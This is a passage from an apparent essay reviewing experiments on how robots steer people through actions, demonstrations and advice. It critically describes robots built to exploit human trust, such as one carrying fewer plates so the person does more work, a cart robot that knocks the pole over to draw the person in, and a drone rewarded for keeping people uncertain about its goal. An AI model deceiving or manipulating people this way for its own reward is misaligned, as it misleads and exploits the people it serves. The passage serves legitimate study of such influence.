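The study with real people tested a physical skill, where there is less room for dispute about what the person should learn. Participants pointed a finger in front of a webcam to guide a robot arm to four places on a table, tracing a diamond. The researchers had altered the arm so that its movements were off in one direction. In one condition, people got used to this by themselves, and in the other, the robot modified their commands to teach them. The robot lost points for any gap between how the person thought the arm behaved and how it actually behaved, and for any difference between the person's command and the arm's movement. Interfering after the person understood the arm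 would therefore only lower its score.

Tian and colleagues trained the learning model on recordings of 12 people and tested it on another 10. Each person in the test did three runs of about a minute with the robot teaching and three learning alone, with a different fault in each condition. The teaching robot started by exaggerating its fault. If the arm tended to drift to one side, the robot made it drift further, and people learned to correct for the drift sooner. Their commands were significantly closer to the ideal ones when the robot taught them than when they learned alone.

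People didn't notice the benefit. They gave similar answers in both conditions when asked whether the arm had become easy to control and whether they understood its physical properties. Tian and colleagues were surprised by this and suggest that the sessions were too short for people to feel the difference. The similar answers would also fit the idea that people adapted without much conscious thought, as they do when they get used to new glasses. But with ten participants, a questionnaire could easily miss a modest difference in how people felt, and people can learn something deliberately and still misjudge how well they did. The result shows that people can gain a skill without sensing that they have, but it doesn't establish whether they learned it deliberately or without much conscious thought.

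For the first few seconds of this demonstration, the robot exaggerates how badly the arm behaves, and its planner predicts that the person will blame the arm for what the robot is adding. That is misleading by most standards, but the robot's reward depends on the person ending up with an accurate idea of the arm. A trick that leads to a true belief is hard to classify under theories that define trickery by the faulty beliefs it causes. It is similar to a driving instructor making a car's brakes feel weaker than they are for the first lap. Most learners would probably forgive this if the instructor explained it afterwards, but they would have more reason to complain if the car belonged to someone who wanted them to keep buying lessons.

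### A robot that relies on being taken at face value

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study robots whose plans depend on the partner reaching a false conclusion. They use "trust" narrowly, to mean that the person assumes the robot's actions serve its task and aren't meant to influence anyone. Suppose someone sends a robot to the kitchen for two plates and it brings back one, although it could have carried both. A trusting person concludes that carrying two must be difficult for it, and fetches the other plate.

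Losey and Sadigh turn this into a game with two rounds. In each round, only one partner can carry plates, and can bring at most two. Both partners get a point for every plate that ends up on the table. In each round, the robot loses 0.2 times the square of the number of plates it carries, and the person loses 0.25 times the square of theirs. If both know these figures, the robot brings two plates in each round and scores 2.4 to the person's 4. With a trusting partner, the robot brings one plate in the first round and none in the second. The person, who now thinks that carrying is very hard for the robot, brings two in the second. The robot's score rises to 2.8, the person's falls to 2, and the table has three plates instead of four.

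The trusting person reasons well from what they assume, so the case fits accounts on which manipulators use people's reasoning against them. Knowing that the robot might be steering them would not be enough to protect them. Losey and Sadigh calculated what would happen with a fully rational partner, who knows that the robot may be carrying one plate just to make an impression. If this partner starts out thinking that a wide range of carrying difficulties is equally likely, the trick still works, because a robot that brings one plate might really find carrying hard. It fails only if the partner already has good reason to think that carrying is easy for the robot.

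Losey and Sadigh analyzed the game by calculation, but they also tested a related idea on ten volunteers. Each used a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance an upright pole on a moving cart. One version of the robot always helped, while the other began by pushing the pole off balance to get the person to take over. With the second version, the pole stayed up less of the time and people did more of the work.

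A questionnaire came closer to measuring what people were thinking than anything in the games with a hidden machine. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pole upright and shared the person's objective averaged 5.60 for the helpful robot and 3.45 for the disruptive one. People also said they had adapted more to the disruptive robot, but felt they understood the two about equally well. Losey and Sadigh conclude that the disruptive robot had misled people about its objective, which was in fact to keep the pole upright.

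That conclusion needs qualifying, because the researchers also rewarded the disruptive robot for getting people involved, so participants who thought it had a different objective from theirs were partly right. It also isn't clear that this belief made them work harder, since a falling pole is a good reason to press a key whatever one thinks of the robot. The researchers could have tested this by having a gust of wind tip the pole instead and comparing how long people stayed in control afterwards. The study gives good evidence that people drew conclusions about the robot's objective, but only weak evidence that those conclusions changed what they did.

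### Why the influence of a robot car faded

The simulated car of Sagheb and colleagues lost much of its influence over 36 encounters. If people could only go along with a robot's moves, the same moves should have kept working. The people who drove in person had first practised alone until they reliably scored as well as an expert, so the decline wasn't simply due to their learning to drive. Instead of driving, the online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass, which gave them more opportunity to think than someone at a steering wheel has. The roundabout was the only place where their behaviour hardly changed, and they had rarely yielded there to begin with.

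This is some of the better evidence that people still respond to reasons while a machine is steering them. Participants scored points for moving forward and lost them for crashing, and the car also lost points for crashes. A driver who fears that a car cutting in will hit them has good reason to yield, but one who has found a way past has much less. Sagheb and colleagues say that people online learned to ignore the car's moves and that people in the driving seat learned to anticipate and avoid them. Anticipation suggests some understanding of what the car would do. Still, a driver whose score goes up after passing might pass more often without forming any view of the car, much as people in the game with a hidden machine could find the best position by watching the bar.

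To keep a robot from losing its influence, Sagheb and colleagues have it track the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and the rules by which the person changes strategy, neither of which it can observe directly. If a driver has started to speed up whenever the robot merges, the robot can stop merging before the habit takes hold.

In an experiment with a simplified version of this approach, eleven people walked back and forth across a room carrying blocks to build a tower, while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. The drone finished its own task sooner if people stopped to let it pass. One version of the drone always gave way when the person came within a certain distance. The other received a bonus for keeping people uncertain about its goal, and in practice it switched at random between giving way early and late. Each person met each version 25 times. The unpredictable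 drone spent significantly less time backing away from people.

In a final study, 20 people drove alongside three different robot cars, meeting each one 60 times. One car used the original method, one used the same method with random variation added to its movements, and one used the full model of how people change. All three slowed people down at first, but only the car with the full model kept doing so. Participants found this car harder to predict than the other two and said they had to change their own driving more because of it.

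These later robots are more concerning than the car whose influence faded. The drone earned its bonus by withholding information people needed to reason about it. Someone who can't tell whether a drone will stop is right to wait, so each decision to wait may be reasonable. But over 25 crossings, a person would normally learn what the drone does and act on that knowledge, and this drone was rewarded for preventing that. Participants in the driving study knew they were changing their behaviour because of the car, so the effect wasn't hidden from them. Predicting the car had helped earlier drivers get round it, but these participants couldn't do so.

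An influence can therefore last without people having accepted it. They might keep yielding because they have learned that yielding is best, out of habit, or because they still can't tell what will happen if they don't. The researchers could have separated these explanations by telling some drivers, after the 30th encounter, exactly how the car decides when to merge. Drivers who had been yielding out of uncertainty should then change at once, while those yielding out of habit might take longer.

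### Steering people to a choice that depends on their goal

The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues steers people in order to find out what they are making, and the method assumes that their goal stays the same throughout. The robot has a list of possible goals and a prediction of how someone with each goal would act. For any situation, it adds up how much these predictions disagree:

M = the sum, over every pair of goals, of the difference between the next moves they predict

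If M is 0, a person would do the same thing whatever they were making, so the robot learns nothing about their goal by watching them. Their next move will probably reveal their goal if M is high. In tests with 30 recipes that share many of their steps, a robot that sought out situations with a high M worked out people's goals earlier and more accurately than rival methods did.

This robot narrows what the person can usefully do, but whether the kale goes into a stew or a salad still depends on what the person has reason to do. Douglas requires roughly this of a nudge when he discusses rational filtering. In Tian and colleagues' simulated tray task, the robot instead steers everyone to the same tray, whichever one they wanted at the start.

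Influence can work against people even when they still act on their own reasons. Ghose and colleagues used the same method in a game of hide-and-seek in which a robot looks for a person. The robot steers the hider to a place where different escape plans call for different moves. The hider has good reasons for the move they choose, but it reveals their plan, so the robot catches them sooner.

It also matters whether people can decline to reveal their goal. In the simulated kitchen, a program that follows the steps of a recipe takes the place of the person. Its possible actions include gathering, pouring, mixing and serving, but not waiting or asking the robot what it is trying to do. Someone in a real kitchen who noticed that the robot had left them only moves that would reveal their goal could stop and wait to see what it did next.

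## What people infer from a demonstration

The people who played against a hidden machine were steered by it even though they never saw its moves. A demonstration, by contrast, needs a viewer, and it usually works best if the viewer also knows what it is for. A cook who sees a robot take a plate on the left learns that the left-hand pass works. If she thinks the robot is teaching her, she can also ask why it showed her that pass instead of the other.

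### Reasoning about a teacher's choice

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, express this kind of reasoning in two linked formulas. A teacher who knows which hypothesis h is true chooses a demonstration d, and the learner knows that the teacher is trying to help. T(d | h) is the probability that the teacher shows d when h is true. The learner's confidence in h is P(h) before seeing d and L(h | d) afterward.

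T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α

L(h | d) = T(d | h)P(h) / Σ T(d | h′)P(h′)

According to the first formula, the more a demonstration would convince the learner of the truth, the more often the teacher chooses it. α sets the strength of this preference. At 0, the teacher picks at random among the demonstrations that fit the truth, and at very high values the teacher always picks the most convincing one. Shafto and colleagues kept α at 1, which makes the probability of choosing a demonstration proportional to the confidence in the truth it would give the learner. The second formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, and its sum runs over every hypothesis the learner is considering.

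Each formula depends on the other's result. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks demonstrations at random, work out what the learner would conclude, recalculate the teacher's choices based on those conclusions, and repeat until the results stop changing.

Suppose the robot can take plates either only on the left or on both sides, and the cook thinks these are equally likely. The robot can show her one pass, which has to be on the left if only the left works. The table gives what happens if both sides work, and what the cook should conclude when she sees a left-hand pass.

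| What the cook assumes | Chance of showing the left if both sides work | Chance of showing the right if both sides work | Her confidence that only the left works, after seeing the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is just working and picks a side at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| It is teaching, first round of the calculation | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Second round | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6/7 |
| Third round | 1/8 | 7/8 | 8/9 |

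To get from the first row to the second, the teacher considers how each pass would affect a cook who should learn that both sides work. A left-hand pass would leave her only 1/3 confident of that, and a right-hand pass would make her certain, so the teacher shows the right three times as often. Each further round brings the cook's confidence closer to 1.

She sees the same left-hand pass in every row. Her extra confidence comes from not seeing a right-hand pass, which a helpful robot would probably have shown her instead if it could.

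Shafto and colleagues stress that the formulas describe the conclusions of this reasoning, and that people may reach them without going through the steps. So if people's answers fit the model, that suggests a process that responds to evidence about the teacher, but it isn't evidence that they deliberated. Levy requires only that kind of responsiveness from a reasoning mechanism.

The researchers tested the model on 73 students with a game about a rectangle on a screen. The 18 students who played the teacher marked points inside or outside the rectangle to help someone else guess where it was. After allowing for area, 87 percent of their inside points were in the corners and 97 percent of their outside points were close to the edge. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points for them drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while students who picked their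 own points to ask about did not.

However, a computer had generated the points from a few fixed patterns, so the students were inferring helpful intentions when there was no teacher. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of what students believed about a teacher, because the other students had picked their own points.

### How people act when they mean to teach

Points on a screen serve only as examples, but most demonstrations also get something done. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, applied the model to whole sequences of moves. In their first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the others earned one that depended on how well a partner did after watching them.

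Often two routes to the goal were equally short, but one seemed for longer to be heading somewhere else. People who were showing the goal to a partner took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. They did this even though reaching the goal would have revealed its location anyway. They also swerved more on the way to one of the goals, which the model hadn't predicted.

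In the second experiment, people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a yellow one. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted points, and they knew which. Those only doing the task took efficient routes. Those demonstrating it wandered across several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them. They returned to tiles they had already visited an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for those only doing the task. The detours carried no penalty in this game, and both groups won about the same number of points.

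To test what human observers learn, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, showed people one of these two kinds of path through the coloured tiles and told half of them that the player was trying to communicate. Seeing a path made for showing multiplied the odds of judging a colour correctly by about 1.5, while being told that the player meant to communicate multiplied them by only 1.14.

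They found a similar pattern in a game with green tiles that could make a player jump two squares. The jump worked three times out of four on some rounds and only one time in four on others. The 320 observers had to say which kind of round they were watching. Players who were trying to show the kind of round jumped more often, and took more jumps that could land them on a tile where they lost points. Even a failed risky jump is informative, because a player who expected it to fail would have been less likely to try it. Watching a player who was trying to show the kind of round more than doubled observers' odds of answering correctly, but telling them about the player's intention made no detectable difference.

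This is evidence against the idea that a demonstration teaches only people who recognise it as one. The action itself is informative, since a player who knows the colours and walks over orange tiles gives good evidence that orange is safe, whatever the player meant by it. Still, observers who weren't told the player's intention may have guessed it, because stepping back and forth between two tiles or passing a plate at half speed is a strange way to reach a goal. Ho and colleagues ran the paths through a model of an observer who is unsure whether the player means to inform anyone, and the showing paths came out as more likely to be deliberate. Asking the human observers why they thought the player had taken such an odd route would show how many of them had concluded the same.

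### Children who stop exploring

Recognising that someone is teaching matters more when the lesson depends on what they leave out. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy made of coloured pipes. It squeaked when someone pulled out a yellow tube, and it had a hidden light, a pad that played notes, and a mirror inside a tube.

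An adult told one group of children, "I'm going to show you how my toy works," and made it squeak twice. She did the same with a second group but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With a third group, she pretended she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. She showed the remaining children the toy without making it squeak. She then encouraged every child to play and figure out how the toy worked.

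| What the adult did | Kinds of action the child tried | Share of playtime spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then broke off | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Seemed to find it by accident | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Did not show it | 6.15 | not measured | 1.15 |

The taught children explored less, and according to the model, they were right to do so. An adult who knows the toy, wants to help and has time to finish would show the child everything interesting it does. If she shows only a squeak, there is probably nothing else to find. That conclusion doesn't follow if she had to stop early, or if she knows no more about the toy than the child does.

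Most of the children had seen the same squeak, but how they explored the toy depended on what the adult's behaviour implied about the rest of it. Douglas doubted that shoppers are sensitive to whether anyone is recommending the food at eye level, but these four- and five-year-olds seem to have been sensitive to a teacher in a similar way.

In a second experiment with 64 children, some watched from a couple of metres away while the adult taught someone else. Those who saw her teach another child found 0.75 other functions on average, close to the 0.50 for children she taught directly. Those who saw her teach a parent found 1.31, and those who saw her squeak the toy for her own amusement found 1.00. This makes sense if a teacher chooses what to show based on what the learner already knows. A watching child can expect the teacher to leave out much the same things for them as for another child,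 but she might skip things with a parent for reasons that don't apply to a child. Bonawitz and colleagues couldn't rule out that children paid less attention when the learner was a parent, though those children learned the squeak just as well.

Teaching doesn't always narrow what children do. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025) reports that preschoolers tried fewer actions only when instruction came with a demonstration. That fits the model, because a teacher who hasn't shown anything yet hasn't left anything out. Ho and colleagues also discuss a 2012 experiment by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman in which a magnetic block picked up paperclips. Some four-year-olds heard "Look, watch this", while others saw an adult put the block on the paperclips without addressing them. The first group tried harder to pick up paperclips with other, non-magnetic blocks, apparently because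 they had concluded that blocks of this kind are magnetic in general.

These experiments relied heavily on words. The adult with the squeaking toy announced that she was teaching, and Bonawitz and colleagues leave open whether a look or a gesture would have had the same effect. A robot that silently demonstrated the left-hand pass might narrow the cook's attention less than one that first said "let me show you how this works".

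### A teacher who leaves things out

The children's inference was reasonable but wrong. The toy had three more functions, and the adult knew it. Bonawitz and colleagues say she acted deceptively. She showed the children something the toy really did, and they misled themselves about the rest by assuming she was being as helpful as she seemed.

Gweon and Asaba (2018) call it a sin of omission when a teacher misleads a learner by giving true but incomplete information. They describe a 2014 experiment in which 6- and 7-year-olds rated a puppet that taught someone about a toy. The children rated the puppet lower if it had left out some of the toy's functions. Six-year-olds also explored a new toy more widely if the teacher demonstrating it had previously left something out.

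Learners can therefore protect themselves, but only once they find out that something was left out. A successful omission makes that less likely, because someone who thinks there is nothing more to find has little reason to look. A cook can detect a lie about hot pans by glancing at the pans, but after a selective demonstration she has no particular place to check.

Bonawitz and colleagues argue that children gain more from a lesson than they lose by exploring less if the teacher knows the subject well and has time to cover it, so they don't conclude that adults should stop teaching. They suggest that letting children play before teaching them could avoid some of the loss. The same order might suit a kitchen, where the cook could try both passes before the robot shows her the one its engineers favour.

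### Chess champions and AlphaZero

Demonstrations are especially useful when the expert can't explain its knowledge. AlphaZero, a program built by Google DeepMind, taught itself to play chess better than any human, but its moves come without explanations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of the program's ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

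To find something to teach, they first searched for patterns in the program's internal activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from the lines it rejected. They tested each pattern by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it. If this helped the weaker version find the right move in new positions, they treated the pattern as a teachable concept. They then dropped concepts they could reconstruct just as well from human games. Much like the teacher in the model, they selected material by its effect on a learner, although their learner was another program.

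Each grandmaster started with 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named the concepts or told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
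|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept because there were only four players and the puzzles varied in difficulty.

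The researchers also point out that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. That habit would help them guess what AlphaZero would play without understanding any particular concept. The researchers controlled for this when they trained the weaker program, by comparing concept positions with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they didn't do the same with the grandmasters. If some of the grandmasters had studied AlphaZero's continuations in unrelated positions and improved just as much, the gain would have had little to do with the concepts.

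The players' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the moves. One explained that a quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight from advancing and left the queen better placed for a later pawn push. AlphaZero's move came without an explanation, so the player had to work out these reasons, and can judge whether they apply in another position.

AlphaZero chose its moves to win, not to teach. The researchers turned them into lessons by selecting the positions. This selection gave the players a reason to look for an idea in moves that one of them called "not natural". They might have dismissed the same moves as mistakes if an opponent had played them.

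### When the demonstrator has another aim

All these learners could learn more from an example if they recognised or assumed that someone had chosen it to teach them. Ho and colleagues made that assumption safe by paying demonstrators according to how well their partners did, but people can't safely assume the same of a robot that steers them.

If the cook doesn't realise that the slow left-hand pass is a demonstration, she loses only what she could have inferred from the teacher's choice. She still sees that the pass works, as Grice's Mr. X could learn from a photograph he found by accident. In the worked example, her confidence that the robot can take plates only on the left rises to 2/3 instead of 4/5 or more. People also learned to control the robot arm that exaggerated its fault, although they probably didn't know it was teaching them. But a learner who mistakes a teaching action for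 ordinary behaviour may misread the parts that make sense only as teaching. The cook, for example, might conclude that the robot is slow on the left.

The outcome is worse if she thinks the robot is teaching her when it has a different aim. Suppose it can take plates on either side but shows her the left because it scores left-hand passes higher. It would have shown her the left whether or not the right worked, so the demonstration is no evidence about the right. Her confidence that only the left works should stay at 1/2. If she thinks the robot is teaching her, it rises to at least 4/5, and she may never try the right-hand pass.

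Suspicion only partly corrects this. If she thinks the robot is equally likely to be teaching or promoting the left, the chance that a robot able to use both sides would demonstrate the left is halfway between 1/4 and 1, or 5/8. Her confidence should then be 1/(1 + 5/8), about 62 percent. That is slightly lower than if she had just watched the robot work, so a demonstration from a teacher whose motives are in doubt can be weaker evidence than an ordinary action.

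The demonstration can mislead her without any failure in her reasoning, just as the lie about the hot pans could. Unlike the lie, it contains no false statement that she could hold against the robot. She can protect herself by asking whether the robot also takes plates on the right, or by holding one out there. Either check would take seconds, but she has no reason to try unless she suspects that the robot left something out.

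## Experiments that compare actions with advice

A cook might ignore a robot's slow pass on the left but switch sides as soon as it says "pass on the left". In several comparisons of this kind, people usually followed words more often than actions. This doesn't show that words engage people's reasoning and actions don't, because people can follow words without thinking and can have good reasons to ignore an action.

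### A robot that blocks the table

In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues asked people online to carry a table out of a room with a robot called HERB. Participants clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The robot works better when it faces the door, because its forward sensor can then detect the exit. To tempt people into the worse arrangement, the researchers told them that the table started slightly turned towards that arrangement. The table didn't move if the person and the robot tried to turn it in opposite directions.

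The robot chose its moves using a model of how people give way. In this model, when the person's plan conflicts with the robot's, the person switches to the robot's plan on the next turn with probability α, which the researchers call adaptability. This probability ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who always switches after one disagreement. The robot doesn't know a new partner's α, so it starts with an estimate and revises it after each disagreement.

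The robot scores 20 if the table leaves the room the better way round and 15 if it leaves the other way, and each turn of delay multiplies the score by 0.9. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a single agreed turn would finish the job. Giving way immediately is worth 15. Holding out for one more turn and then giving way is worth

0.9 × (20α + 15(1 − α)) = 13.5 + 4.5α

which is more than 15 only if α is above 1/3. If the robot starts out thinking that α is equally likely to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, its average estimate is 0.5, so it holds out. If the person then refuses to switch, the higher values become less likely and the average falls to 0.25, so the robot gives way. The real robot had a longer task and based its first estimates on earlier participants, but it too insisted with people who seemed likely to switch and gave in to the rest. In pilot studies, people had lost trust in a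 robot that never adapted to them.

To include speech, the researchers added a second probability, c, that a person switches after a spoken command. In their model, a statement about what the robot knows can raise α. The model doesn't represent why a person switches. Someone who realises that the robot can't see the door and someone who is tired of clicking have the same α if they switch equally readily.

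In the main experiment, 151 people each worked with one of three versions of the robot. A follow-up with 52 people tested a more assertive statement.

| What the robot could do when they disagreed | Share of people who switched |
|---|---|
| Keep turning the table its own way | 60% |
| Also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |
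| Follow-up: also say "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |

The robot that gave a command did significantly better than the silent robot and the robot that said "I think I know". The differences between 60 and 79 percent and between 79 and 90 percent were not statistically significant.

### What the command added

The robot could block the table in every condition, so the experiment compared blocking alone with blocking plus speech. Some people in the command group switched after a single disagreement and never heard the robot speak. The blocking may not have been purely wordless either, because in the sessions the researchers used to estimate α, people saw an on-screen message that they had tried to turn the table a different way from the robot.

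A stuck table gives people a reason to try the other direction, much as refused plates give the cook a reason to pass on the left. The 40 percent who held out against the silent robot had no evidence that its way was better, and holding out worked, because the robot eventually gave in. They may have considered the block and found no reason to change their minds, so their resistance isn't evidence that the robot's action bypassed their reasoning.

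Nikolaidis and colleagues describe "I think I know the best way" as telling people *why* the robot is acting as it does. But the robot only claims to know better and gives no reason that anyone could check. Many participants doubted it. One wrote that "maybe he knew a better way or maybe he was programmed to oppose me", and the evidence they had was consistent with both. In the follow-up, several people still thought the robot was wrong. Doubting an unsupported claim takes some thought, so the people who refused to switch may have been reasoning more than those who obeyed the command.

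Yet the command also prompted some people to look for a reason. One suggested, correctly, that the robot "wanted to see the doorway", and another that it was easier for the person to move than for the robot. Participants wrote these comments afterwards, so they may have been making sense of something they had already done. Still, at least one person found the right reason after an order that gave none, whereas the statement meant to explain the robot's behaviour mostly made people wonder about its motives.

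Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier driving study by Jeamin Koo and others, in which telling drivers "There is an obstacle ahead" improved their driving and messages about what the car was doing made it worse. Drivers can see the obstacle for themselves. Similarly, the table-carrying robot could say that its forward camera can't see the door. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest trying this but didn't test it, so their experiment has no counterpart to the cook hearing about the hot pans. They also suggest that when people carry tables repeatedly, the robot could let them watch it fail to find the exit, which would give them a reason they could check without the robot speaking.

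### Advice and actions with the same information

A fairer comparison would make the words and the action equally informative. Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, designed a game to do this. Eight people took turns. Each had a secret number between −10 and 10, and predicted whether the eight numbers would add up to at least zero (choice A) or less than zero (choice B). A correct prediction earned $2. In one version, each player after the first saw the previous player's choice before seeing her own number. In another, she saw the choice he advised her to make instead. She then set a cutoff, and the computer chose A for her if her number was above it and B if it was below.

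The first player knows only his own number, so his best cutoff is 0. If he uses it and chooses A, his number must be between 0 and 10, and on average it will be 5. The second player should therefore choose A unless her own number is below −5. Later players should rely on the previous player even more, because that player's choice also reflects the choices before it. By the eighth turn, the best cutoff after the previous player chooses A is −8.2.

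Advisers earned an extra $1 if the next player was right, which gave them a reason to be honest. In theory, the best advice an adviser can give is the letter he has just played. A player who learns "A" should therefore respond the same way whether "A" was her predecessor's choice or his advice. In practice, players treated the two very differently. The table shows how often they set a cutoff that favoured the letter they had learned.

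| What the player learned | Favoured that letter | Cutoff of zero | Favoured the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor's action | 44.2% | 16.6% | 39.2% |
| Predecessor's advice | 74.1% | 9.1% | 16.8% |
| Both, and they agreed | 84.2% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Both, and they conflicted | 60.2% favoured the advice | 15.7% | 24.1% favoured the action |

Action and advice conflicted in only about one case in six. Siding with the advice in these cases was probably sensible, because players gave advice after seeing their own number, whereas the computer chose their action using a cutoff they had set beforehand. Conflicts were most likely when someone had set an extreme cutoff and then drew a number close to it. With a cutoff of −8 and a number of −7, for example, the computer plays A for someone who now has some reason to doubt that choice.

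This difference in timing might also explain why people followed advice more often overall. To check, Çelen and colleagues ran a version without advice or cutoffs, in which people saw their own number before choosing a letter. When their number favoured a different letter from the one their predecessor had chosen, they copied the predecessor 46.5 percent of the time. The researchers compared this with the 44.2 and 74.1 percent, but the figures aren't directly comparable. A player setting a cutoff should always favour her predecessor's letter, whereas a second player who already knows that her number is −7 should not copy a predecessor who chose A. Based on the theoretical cutoffs, ideal players would have copied their predecessor in about 71 percent of the cases where the number and the predecessor's choice conflicted.

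The share of correct decisions is easier to compare. It was about 63 percent in both versions where people saw only actions, 72 percent with advice alone and 77 percent with advice and actions together. So the timing doesn't explain the difference, and advice did improve people's decisions.

In this game, people who resisted their predecessor's actions were ignoring useful evidence. But those who followed the advice could have done so without working anything out, because the advice was a single letter with no reason attached. Çelen and colleagues suggest that giving advice makes people think the problem through again, and that recipients know this. If so, it is rational to follow advice more often than actions. However, the results would look much the same if people simply tended to do as they were told.

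The players whose actions others saw were also trying to win $2, not to influence anyone. But the robot's left-hand pass is staged to influence the cook, so the 44.2 percent doesn't measure how people respond to steering by action.

### A tip about two lakes

*Trusting and learning from others* (Hertz, Bell and Raihani, 2021) also compared advice with actions that people merely observed, with 1,492 participants. In each part of the study, participants chose 15 times between two lakes to fish in. One yielded 5.5 fish on average and the other 4, but catches varied enough that the worse lake sometimes looked better. After the fourth catch, participants received advice from an expert player in one part, saw an expert's choice in another, and got no help in a third. The expert always favoured the better lake.

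People were more likely to take the advice than to copy the expert's choice. The difference had shrunk by the last ten turns. In those turns, people chose the better lake 78 percent of the time after advice, 75 percent after observing the expert and 70 percent with no help.

They also decided faster after advice, which Hertz and colleagues take as a sign of less deliberation. If so, words produced more compliance with less deliberation, the reverse of what critics of silent steering might expect. But the evidence is fairly weak. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis of response times, and people may respond more slowly to an observed choice simply because they have to work out what it implies about the lakes. Quickly accepting a tip from an expert can also be reasonable.

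Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about paranoid thoughts were less likely to take the advice straight away, but no less likely to copy the expert's choice. This suggests that taking advice depended on trust, because an adviser's intentions matter in a way that the intentions of someone you merely watch do not. But paranoid people are suspicious whether or not they have grounds to be, so the result doesn't show that people were sensitive to signs of an untrustworthy adviser, which Hinchman thinks reasonable trust requires. A better test would be to tell half the participants that the adviser earns more when the participants catch less. Hertz and colleagues also can't rule out that some people followed the advice because they felt obliged to.

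Advice can distort how people learn from their own experience. In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011) had 21 people choose repeatedly from four decks of cards after an adviser had recommended one. They picked the recommended deck 41.5 percent of the time and another deck with identical payoffs 21.5 percent of the time, and the preference lasted throughout the experiment. The best-fitting explanation was that people valued outcomes more when they came from the recommended deck. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* describes this as people finding it rewarding in itself to follow advice, and cites work in which learners favoured advice over their own experience even when the advice was wrong. If bypassing someone's reasoning means making them respond worse to reasons, a plain spoken recommendation can do it.

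### Reasons from earlier players or a record of what they did

Most of the advice in these experiments was a recommendation without reasons, but in *The Impact of Naïve Advice and Observational Learning in Beauty-contest Games*, Kocher, Sutter and Wakolbinger (2007) gave people advice that included reasons. In their game, three players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins €7. The target can't be above 66.7, so nobody should pick a higher number. If everyone realises this, nobody should go above 44.4, and the same reasoning repeats down to 0. Most people stop after a step or two, and researchers call the number of steps a player's depth of reasoning.

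Each group played four rounds, and one member had extra information. In some groups, this was a table of the average numbers and targets from earlier games. In others, it was four handwritten sheets on which earlier players had suggested a first number, explained it and described a strategy for later rounds. The advice varied in quality, with one writer explaining that numbers tend to fall because of the multiplication by two-thirds and another recommending slowly increasing them.

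People who read the sheets won €17.03 on average, compared with €5.48 for the uninformed members of their groups. Those who read the table won €11.76, not significantly more than the €8.16 won by the uninformed members of their groups, and had a clear advantage only in the first round. But sheet readers did not win significantly more than table readers, so the evidence that advice was more useful than the record is only suggestive.

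Kocher and colleagues estimated a depth of reasoning of 3.13 for sheet readers and 2.36 for table readers. They calculated these figures from each group's average first number, counting a lower number as deeper reasoning, so the difference is not direct evidence that advice makes people think harder. The four sheets suggested 27, 13.5, 0 and 30, which average 17.6, and their readers picked 18 on average. The first target in the table was 21.9, and its readers picked 22.6 on average. A player who averaged the four suggestions without understanding any of the explanations would still have been rated as reasoning deeply.

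Sheet readers did better than they would have by adopting any one of the four suggested numbers, so they had probably combined the advice in some way. None of the table readers, who saw only what others had done, simply copied the targets. They were therefore thinking for themselves, but not very successfully, since simulations suggest that copying would have earned them more. Kocher and colleagues suspect that the contradictions between the sheets forced readers to form their own opinion. If they are right, a cook might think more about hot pans after hearing two colleagues disagree about them than after hearing one confident robot.

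### Go players and the machine's analysis

For a year and a half after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, professional Go players could study its published moves but not the analysis behind them. In October 2017, developers released an open-source program, Leela Zero, and analysis tools followed. These tools show the program's candidate moves, its estimate of each move's chance of leading to a win, and its replies to the alternatives.

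Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used this sequence of events to compare learning from actions with learning from analysis. They took 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020 and calculated for each one

gap = chance of winning after the program's best move − chance of winning after the player's move

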